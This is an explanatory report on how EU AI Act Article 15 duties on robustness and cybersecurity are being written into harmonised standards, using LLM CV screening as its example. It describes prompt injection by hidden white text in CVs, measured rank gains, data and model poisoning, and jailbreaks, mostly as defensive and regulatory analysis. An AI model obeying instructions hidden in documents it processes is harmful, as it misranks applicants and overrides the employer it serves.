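# Specifying adversarial robustness requirements in European harmonised standards for AI

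## What does European law require of AI systems under attack?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was heavily amended in July 2026. Much as with the EU's rules on toys or lifts, whoever puts a product on the market must first show that it meets the legal requirements. AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk must be resilient both to ordinary errors and to deliberate attempts to make them go wrong. The Act sets no metric or pass mark for resilience. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail.

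Software that screens job applications shows the problem well. Employers increasingly give CVs to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which compares each CV with the job description and ranks the candidates. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text aimed at the screening software in about 1 per cent of them. The methods are simple, such as white letters on a white page or type one point high. Recruiters can't see this text, but the program that extracts text from the PDF file passes it on to the model. More than nine in ten of the hidden passages only listed extra skills or experience, and the rest contained instructions to the model.

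Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much such text can improve a candidate's ranking. They gave two language models a job description for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic CVs, one of which included an added sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified. When the ten CVs were equally good, the sentence raised the candidate an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. In a mixed pool, where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, a blunter instruction to prefer the candidate whatever the CV contained moved a weaker applicant up 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gains collapsed once most applicants used the trick. The experiment covers one job and two models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact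 figures are a poor guide to the tools on sale today. The gap between the models matters more, because a buyer could not have known without a test that the same sentence would strongly affect one and barely affect the other.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave wrongly, usually through crafted input. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the model has to process, so that the model acts on the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

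### Where a CV screener sits in the AI Act

The Act regulates AI mainly by use. It prohibits a few practices, puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest largely alone. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an independent check before sale.

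Screening CVs falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. The language model inside the screener falls under a separate chapter of the Act on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' systems. That chapter's rules on attacks apply only to the most capable models. The screener's provider, meaning whoever puts it on the market under their own name, is responsible for the finished system even if they bought the model from someone else. The employer who uses the screener is its deployer and has lighter duties. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), working with developers and compliance staff at a bank, chose this arrangement as a stress test for the Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

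Before sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as demonstrating whether a high-risk system has fulfilled the Act's requirements. The provider does this alone for recruitment software, but for some other systems a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, must take part. If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

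### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The requirement on attacks stands in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 binds the Commission instead of providers. The Commission must work with bodies such as metrology authorities (public measurement institutes) to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness, but covers cybersecurity, if at all, only through a general reference to other performance metrics. This omission matters if adversarial attacks fall under cybersecurity rather than robustness.

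Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13, on information for deployers, extends this to the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. An employer buying a CV screener should therefore receive some statement about attacks, but the provider chooses how to measure resistance to them.

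Article 15(4) covers unintended failures. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These may include backup and fail-safe plans. Systems that continue to learn after sale need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as input. A screening system that learned from its own shortlists would clearly need them. Some papers number these provisions differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), for instance, places resilience to errors in Article 15(3) and feedback loops in 15(4), whereas the Act has both in 15(4).

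Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

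| Named in Article 15(5) | What it means | Illustration for a CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data | Someone plants fake "successful" CVs in the records from which the tool learns |
| Model poisoning | An attacker tampers with pre-trained components | A doctored text-analysis model finds its way into the product |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An attacker designs inputs that make the model err | An applicant hides text in a CV |
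| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts information about the model or its training data | Someone coaxes out details of earlier applicants |
| Model flaws | The Act offers no explanation | A readiness to obey any command that appears in a document |

Prompt injection is not named, but it fits easily in the third row. The last row, "model flaws", is hard to interpret because a flaw is a property of the model, while the other four entries are things an attacker does. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the closest legal reading of the article so far, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) take the term to mean flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific weaknesses, and ask the standards bodies to settle its meaning.

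They also propose a test for "AI-specific", another term that the Act leaves undefined. A weakness is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules. In the hireEZ CVs, a hidden command would have no effect on a simple keyword counter, so a model's tendency to obey it is an AI-specific weakness. But a hidden list of skills works on the keyword counter at least as well as on the language model. On this test, most of the manipulation that Zhang and colleagues found exploits an ordinary vulnerability, a text extractor that picks up text human readers cannot see. The general duty of resilience in paragraph 5 still applies to this vulnerability, but the detailed list of measures does not.

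### Robustness or cybersecurity?

Article 15 of the AI Act probably covers adversarial robustness, the machine-learning term for resistance to crafted inputs, under cybersecurity rather than robustness. Nolte and colleagues read robustness in paragraph 4 as concerning unintentional disturbances and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 as concerning deliberate ones. On this reading, what the Act calls robustness matches what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, for example a medical model's ability to cope with images from a new X-ray machine.

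The drafting history supports treating resilience to attack as a matter of cybersecurity. The Act builds on ethics guidelines written by a Commission expert group in 2019, which placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". A 2020 Commission white paper kept it under robustness, and the Commission then moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the non-binding explanations that precede the articles, still uses the older scheme, and Nolte and colleagues regard it as a leftover.

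The text of the Act better supports the reading by cause. Adversarial examples appear in Article 15(5), among the cybersecurity measures, and recital 76, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts adversarial attacks among cyberattacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) instead takes robustness in Article 15 to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, which is how the technical literature ordinarily uses the term.

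Distinguishing attacks from accidents by intention creates legal and practical difficulties. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which governs security certification, counts accidental as well as deliberate events as cyber threats. A certificate under that law can serve as proof of the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as it covers the same ground, so one procedure can involve two definitions of cybersecurity. In practice, intention can also be hard to detect. Hidden text in a CV can be a trick or the result of a badly made template, and Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate step to their detector to tell the two apart. The screener receives the same characters either way. The writer's intention decides which paragraph of Article 15 applies, but a test file doesn't show intention, and an engineer would probably run the same test for both.

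The scope of the phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. It plainly covers a job applicant who tries to steer a CV screener's ranking, because the employer has authorised the applicant only to submit a CV. It is harder to say whether it covers a recruiter who gets the company's own screener to ignore its safeguards. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety constraints, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but the person who writes a jailbreak is often an authorised user of the system.

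### How much resilience is enough?

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, while paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient to attacks, with solutions appropriate to the risk. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness. On this wording, the duty to withstand errors is stricter than the duty to withstand attacks. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers can mostly control faults, whereas attackers adapt and nobody can foresee every attack.

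In practice, the difference between "as possible" and "appropriate" may be small. Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9, on risk management, allows some residual risk to remain if it is acceptable. "As possible" therefore requires well below the technical maximum, and "appropriate" can require a great deal where the stakes are high. Neither expression sets a numerical threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* also finds the definition of robustness insufficiently specified, and expresses doubt that the coming standards will be detailed enough to help.

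The Act also does not explain "consistently" or "lifecycle". A researcher might measure consistency by how far a score varies over time, but someone would still have to decide how much variation is too much. The Act leaves the choice of metric open too. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on clean data with its accuracy on disturbed data, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. The CV experiment shows a similar problem. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the milder sentence, stronger candidates improved their rank in 59 per cent of trials and weaker ones in 41 per cent, which suggests that the screener still takes quality into account. But weaker candidates rose 3.0 places on average and stronger ones 1.5, partly because a candidate near the top has little room to rise. A provider free to choose the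 metric could report whichever figure looked better.

The Act regulates systems, while most research on attacks concerns models. Nolte and colleagues infer from the list in paragraph 5 that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system. Assessing each component is sensible, but combining the results is harder because defences interact. For example, hireEZ now runs detectors that compare what a human would see on the page with what the machine extracts, so a screener can be hard to fool even if the language model inside it is easy to fool. There is no agreed method for combining such results, and paragraph 5 does not prescribe one.

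A provider that buys its model may also be unable to examine the most important component of its system. Punzi and colleagues point out that a model developer owes its business customers only a subset of the documentation it must keep for the authorities. Article 25(4) is meant to close this gap by requiring a written agreement on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, strengthened this rule, which now expressly names AI models among the things supplied, and a breach can lead to a fine. The rule exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not developers who release a general-purpose model under an open-source licence.

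### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems also fall under a second law. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, broadly hardware and software on the EU market. Its Article 12 offers a shortcut. The law deems a high-risk AI system to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

- the product meets the security requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's first annex;
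- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet those in Part II;
- the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer vouches for the product, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, the shortcut mainly spares manufacturers a second set of paperwork. A manufacturer cannot rely on general security hygiene alone, because it must still demonstrate the level required by Article 15 of the AI Act, which is an undefined "appropriate" level. Under Recital 51, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

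Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with that Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements but not its requirements on accuracy and robustness. The classification of attacks with crafted input therefore has practical consequences. If they are a matter of cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues hold, the Cyber Resilience Act route can cover them. On the reading in *Regulating AI Agents*, it would not, and the provider would have to prove compliance separately. Recital 51 favours the first view.

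Products covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act normally go through the AI Act's conformity assessment. However, if the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as important or critical and the AI Act would let its provider assess it alone, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures apply to the security part. The 2026 amendment wrote the shortcut into the AI Act as well, as Article 42(3), to make it more visible. EU legislators stated that the relationship between the two laws stays the same.

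### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The original AI Act would have applied it to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Machinery is no longer on the main list in Annex I, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

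The legislators explained in the recitals that they postponed the duties because standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself), guidance and the national supervisory authorities were all late. They considered that applying the duties on time would have raised compliance costs beyond what the original date could justify. The regulation fixes the new dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The Cyber Resilience Act's shortcut becomes available on 11 December 2027, according to the firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of that law, nine days after recruitment tools come under Article 15.

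A system of a type already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a CV screener in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged product to private employers without ever showing that it withstands instructions hidden in a CV as white text. Replacing the screener's language model would seem to be a significant change, but the Act does not settle this.

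## How does a legal duty become a harmonised standard?

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. Two private associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart), write most of those standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In June 2021, three years before the AI Act became law, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, which is drafting the standards meant to supply the technical detail for Article 15 of the Act.

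Each text goes through nine steps, which follow from a 2012 EU regulation on standardisation and the associations' own rules. A company gains a legal benefit only at the last step.

| Step | Who acts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards, and they may refuse | Fixes which articles of the Act the standards must cover, and by when |
| Work item | CEN and CENELEC register a project | National bodies may not publish standards that would undercut it |
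| Working draft | A working group of JTC 21 writes the text | None |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | None |
| Comment resolution | The working group answers the comments and revises the text | None |
| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the final text | Approval makes it a European standard |
| Publication | CEN, CENELEC and the national bodies issue it | Companies may use it, but it gives no presumption of conformity |
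| Assessment | The Commission compares it with the request and the Act | None until the Commission decides |
| Citation | The Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity, and the standard becomes part of EU law |

Once a product complies with a cited standard, the presumption of conformity means that authorities must disprove conformity, according to the European Commission. Suppose a cited standard specified how the provider of a CV screener should test for hidden text. A provider whose screener passed the test could submit the report, and an authority that still found the screener too easy to fool would have to show why. Standards remain voluntary, so a provider can instead make its own case from the text of Article 15.

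### What the Commission asked for

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In June 2025 the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that follows the final text of the Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. Few people probably took that date literally, and slides on JTC 21 published by the Council of the European Union give the deadline as August 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

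The Commission's standardisation request covers ten subjects, three of which (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) come from Article 15. Its only specific instruction on robustness is that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)". On cybersecurity, it repeats this wording for Article 15(5) and adds only that the standards must take "due account" of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act.

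For drafting purposes, the standardisation request assigns attacks that use crafted input to the cybersecurity standard and accidental failures to the robustness standard, in line with the reading by Nolte and colleagues. A court could still interpret Article 15 differently, but the standards writers have to follow the request.

The Commission asked for more on accuracy than on robustness or cybersecurity. The standards on accuracy must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics and, where justified, must offer tools and metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". The passages on robustness and cybersecurity mention neither metrics nor levels, so the drafters of those two standards can rely only on a general clause, which applies to all ten subjects and calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.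 CEN and CENELEC could set a threshold for resistance to attack under the request, but nothing in it clearly obliges them to.

The request also limits how far the standards can rely on new research. They must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as technology "accepted as good practice" and which need not include scientific work still at an experimental stage. This rule is sensible for fire doors or pressure vessels, but attacks on language models change much faster, so the good practice available to a committee may be a defence that attackers already know how to get round.

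JTC 21 also cannot simply adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, because it may use only those that fit the Act's purpose and definitions. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The committee can borrow methods from ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but a provider that followed the series would get no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited a European standard based on it.

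Every harmonised standard must include an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists what the standard does not cover. If the cybersecurity standard did not cover the "model flaws" in Article 15(5), for example, the annex would have to list them as uncovered, and the presumption of conformity would not extend to them.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The newsletter is the best public record of its work, because the working documents are confidential.

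Five working groups share the work. WG 1 coordinates and runs a forum to identify gaps, overlaps and clashing terms between the groups. WG 2 handles risk and quality management, and WG 3 handles datasets, bias and test methods for fields such as computer vision. The two groups that matter for Article 15 are WG 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", and WG 5, on cybersecurity. WG 4 writes a multi-part "trustworthiness framework" that includes accuracy and robustness. Different groups therefore handle accidents and attacks, which the Act distinguishes, even though one test may serve for both.

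An editor circulates a draft within the working group, collects comments and proposes an answer to each. Experts who disagree file "reconsideration requests", which the group debates in meetings. This can be slow. The risk management draft received more than 400 such requests. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the accuracy and robustness draft was revised in December 2025 and that experts could file requests until 27 January, with two days of meetings on them by the end of that month.

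Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, says a few large technology companies are over-represented on the committee. The European Commission replies that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It relies on a survey the committee ran in spring 2025, which 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. ETUC cautions that the sample may not be fully representative. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

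Four organisations that receive EU funding to represent wider interests also take part: Small Business Standards, the consumer body ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and ETUC. Small Business Standards leads WG 2, ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ECOS mostly observes.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and flag problems but do not vote or draft. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard, provided that the text follows the law. However, it can refuse to cite a standard, which gives its comments considerable weight. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. At Copenhagen the Commission announced that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry. It had already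 found that the cybersecurity draft needed a series of improvements to qualify for citation. WG 5 began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise".

The Commission's reviewers check each standard against a list of criteria. The standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification. Its requirements must concern the product and its design, not the competence or resources of the company. A clause telling providers to "carry out suitable adversarial testing" would be unlikely to pass because it is too vague, and a clause telling them to hire experienced testers would fail because it concerns the company rather than the product.

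### The dispute over speed

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional package of measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups "for information and final comments". If a draft succeeded at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments received for the next version.

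Some committee members objected. The package moves the writing of six standards from open working groups to a handful of people, and it makes the enquiry less useful for improving a text. If a university laboratory pointed out at enquiry that the cybersecurity draft ignored a whole class of attacks, and everyone agreed, a majority in favour of the draft would still send it to publication with that gap. Providers could then rely on that edition until a new one replaced it.

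CEN and CENELEC answered that the measure is temporary, that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The last point has some merit because national bodies vote at enquiry and can stop a text they dislike, as they did within months.

How much a small drafting group can help depends on why the standards are late, and people who know the process disagree about that. The Commission told the Copenhagen meeting that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise, and supported the package. Smith, in *What happened*, an article on the delays, points instead to the size and diversity of the committee and to subjects on which no state of the art exists. A drafting group makes it easier to agree on wording, but it can do little where researchers have no settled way to measure a property. Resistance to attack is one of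 the more likely examples.

### From enquiry to citation: the case of EN 18286

Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, has clearly completed the whole route. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, which is the set of internal rules and records a company uses to keep its systems compliant. The standard does little to establish whether a given system resists attack, but its history shows how the later steps work.

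The draft went to public enquiry in late 2025. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, even if they don't belong to it. The draft failed when the enquiry closed in January 2026, because too few national bodies were in favour and their share of the population-weighted vote was too low. It had drawn 1,288 comments, and the editor had to propose a resolution for each. Remaining disagreements went to a five-day meeting in London in March. Only drafts that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote, so this one could not.

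CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised text on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* called it the first standard in support of the Act, but adoption alone gave providers no legal advantage. The presumption of conformity began on 14 October, when the Commission published its implementing decision in the Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert records. That was about nine months after the failed enquiry ended and three months after adoption.

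If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A government could use this formal procedure to challenge the cybersecurity standard if security researchers found a simple way to defeat systems that had passed its tests.

### Why cited standards count as law

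*James Elliott Construction* (2016), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, shows why citation of a harmonised standard matters beyond the individual provider. The case arose from an Irish dispute over defective crushed stone in a building. The stone's required quality depended on a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body. The Court held that it could because the standard was part of EU law. The legislature had provided for the standard, the Commission had requested and supervised it, and publication of its reference had given it legal effects. The Court also expected the Commission to monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts before publication.

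In the second case, usually known as *Malamud*, Carl Malamud's organisation Public.Resource.Org and the association Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright and commercial interest. In March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

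Together the judgments mean that judges could interpret a cited cybersecurity standard, and that a rejected job applicant could ask to read the test the employer's screening system had passed. The Commission limits this to cited standards. In its view, a draft has no legal effects and so is not part of EU law, and neither are the agendas, minutes and expert contributions behind it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

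Corporate Europe Observatory challenged this position in July 2025 with a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants declare their clients, and improve the balance of interests. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

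The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process before, during and after drafting, but insisted that the process belongs to private organisations with their own rules. Under those rules, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and working documents must stay within the bodies that cooperate on them. The Commission added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income from selling standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. These would exclude AI providers, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs.

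That last argument is reasonable about membership, but it does not explain why participants' affiliations should stay secret, since an expert can declare an interest and still take part. Anjinho seems to have seen a similar gap. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring role and its efforts at inclusion, but found the questions about transparency still open. She noted that the *Malamud* judgment did not decide whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her team asked to meet Commission officials before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness. She does not appear to have published a decision since.

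How a requirement was chosen matters more for a pass mark than for most clauses. The enquiry draft might show that one attack in twenty is allowed to succeed, but the minutes would show whether that figure came from experiments, a compromise or a company whose product would narrowly pass.

### Where the drafts on Article 15 stand

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), is the furthest advanced of the three under Article 15. DIN dates the start of the project to 5 November 2024. The schedule in CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) had the draft reaching public enquiry by 27 August 2025, but it did so only on 7 May 2026, after the rewrite. National deadlines for comments fell in July, with Germany's on the 15th. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry, and the draft has not become a published standard. DIN (2026) sells the English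 text of the draft from 149.80 euros.

Formally, the standards work on accuracy and robustness has returned to an earlier stage. A single draft covering both, prEN 18229-2, had a final working group version in early 2026 and was about to go to the Commission for its check. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and included no draft on accuracy or robustness. The two subjects then became separate projects, 18229-4 for accuracy and 18229-5 for robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the robustness part shows a start date of 4 August 2026. The Commission's check may have prompted the split, but the public record does not give the reason.

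| Subject | Number | Group | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | WG 2 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | WG 5 | Enquiry from May to July 2026, no result announced |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | WG 2 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | 18229-4 | WG 4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | 18229-5 | WG 4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
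| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 to -3 | WG 4 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias, datasets | prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | WG 3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | WG 2 | In development in July 2026 |

If the cybersecurity draft takes as long after its enquiry as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around April 2027, about eight months before Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment software. The citation would come sooner if the enquiry result is clean and later if the draft has to be rewritten again. The timing of the robustness standard is harder to predict. The cybersecurity project took eighteen months to go from registration to enquiry, and at that pace the robustness draft would reach enquiry in February 2028, after the duties have begun. It will probably get there sooner, because WG 4 can reuse most of its earlier text.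 Both projects could still run past February 2027, when the Commission's request expires. The Commission would then have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025, because a standard counts as harmonised only if it is written in response to one.

### If the standards do not arrive

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications by implementing act if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are slightly more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

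The first condition is easy to meet, as the August 2025 deadline has passed. The second is more doubtful for cybersecurity, where a complete draft exists, than for robustness. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. Guidance would be quicker to write, but it gives no presumption of conformity, so a provider that followed it would still have to show that its system met Article 15.

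If the Commission wrote common specifications, it would also face the problem that has slowed the committee. It could easily put a number in an implementing act, but someone would have to know which number is defensible.

### One standard for two laws

Some manufacturers, such as those making medical devices that contain AI, must comply with both the AI Act and an older product law. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 changed Article 40(2) to require the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with both laws together. Where appropriate, these should be harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity under each law. The legislators hoped to spare companies duplicate tests, reports and assessments.

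According to the recital behind the new duty, the joint documents should build on standards already cited under the AI Act and under the product law. No standard on attacks and errors has yet been cited under the AI Act. A committee for medical devices could start drafting now, but it would have to guess at the horizontal requirements, those for all AI systems, that its text has to match. The gap also affects conformity assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards do without an outside assessor. Under the same regulation, this option now requires cited standards or common specifications for every requirement in Articles 8 to 15 if the product is a high-risk AI product. Without one for robustness, the manufacturer cannot use the option, even if all the other requirements are covered.

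## What do the draft standards say about adversarial attacks?

Of the standards planned for Article 15, only the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is available to outsiders, and they have to pay for most of it. The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) stops on page 13 of more than fifty. It contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and roughly the first half of the definitions, but only the titles and page numbers of the clauses on attacks and tests.

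Nobody seems to have published an account of what the draft's individual clauses require. The announcement of Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, a webinar for people who wanted to comment, describes the draft in one sentence as requirements and controls against AI-specific threats, including adversarial attacks. However, the clause titles show what a provider must do and in what order, and the definitions raise several legal problems.

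### The steps for a provider

Clause 5 sets out a general framework, and the next seven clauses give the provider a fixed sequence to follow. The CV screener examples here are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The provider describes the system's context, its operating conditions and the assets that need protection, such as the language model and the prompt that tells it how to rank candidates.
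2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** It identifies weaknesses specific to AI, such as the model's readiness to obey commands inside a document.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** It works out who could exploit them, for instance applicants who hide text in their CVs.
4. **Risks (clause 9).** It decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** It selects and builds defences.
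6. **Tests (clause 11).** It checks whether they work.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** It records all of this, including what the instructions for use must tell the employer.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. If the maker of a CV screener never thinks of hidden text, it will have no reason to build a defence under clause 10 or run a test under clause 11. Clause 8.3, on the scope of AI-specific threats, could prevent this by listing threats that every provider must consider. But it is about a page long, and the examples of threats are in Annex A, which is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

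Clause 10 covers the five items in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws, with separate headings under each for the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A "detect" measure identifies an attack or attempted attack, and a "control" measure limits its consequences over time. For hidden text in a CV, a provider could prevent the attack by deleting everything a human reader would not see, and detect it by comparing the extracted text with the visible page. It could respond by sending the CV to a recruiter, resolve the problem by repairing the text extractor, and control the consequences by ensuring that no applicant is rejected on the ranking alone.

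The Commission may object to clause 9 because the draft defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for "loss or disruption caused by an incident". The wording comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note adds harm to an organisation. But if an attack moves a weaker applicant up four places in a ranking, the employer loses little, while an honest applicant may drop off the shortlist. The AI Act's definition of risk covers harm to that person. The working group knows this, since the draft also reproduces the Act's definition and mentions fundamental rights in its introduction, but the headings of clause 9 refer to cybersecurity risks, the narrower term. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 over a similar mismatch.

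### How much space the attacks get

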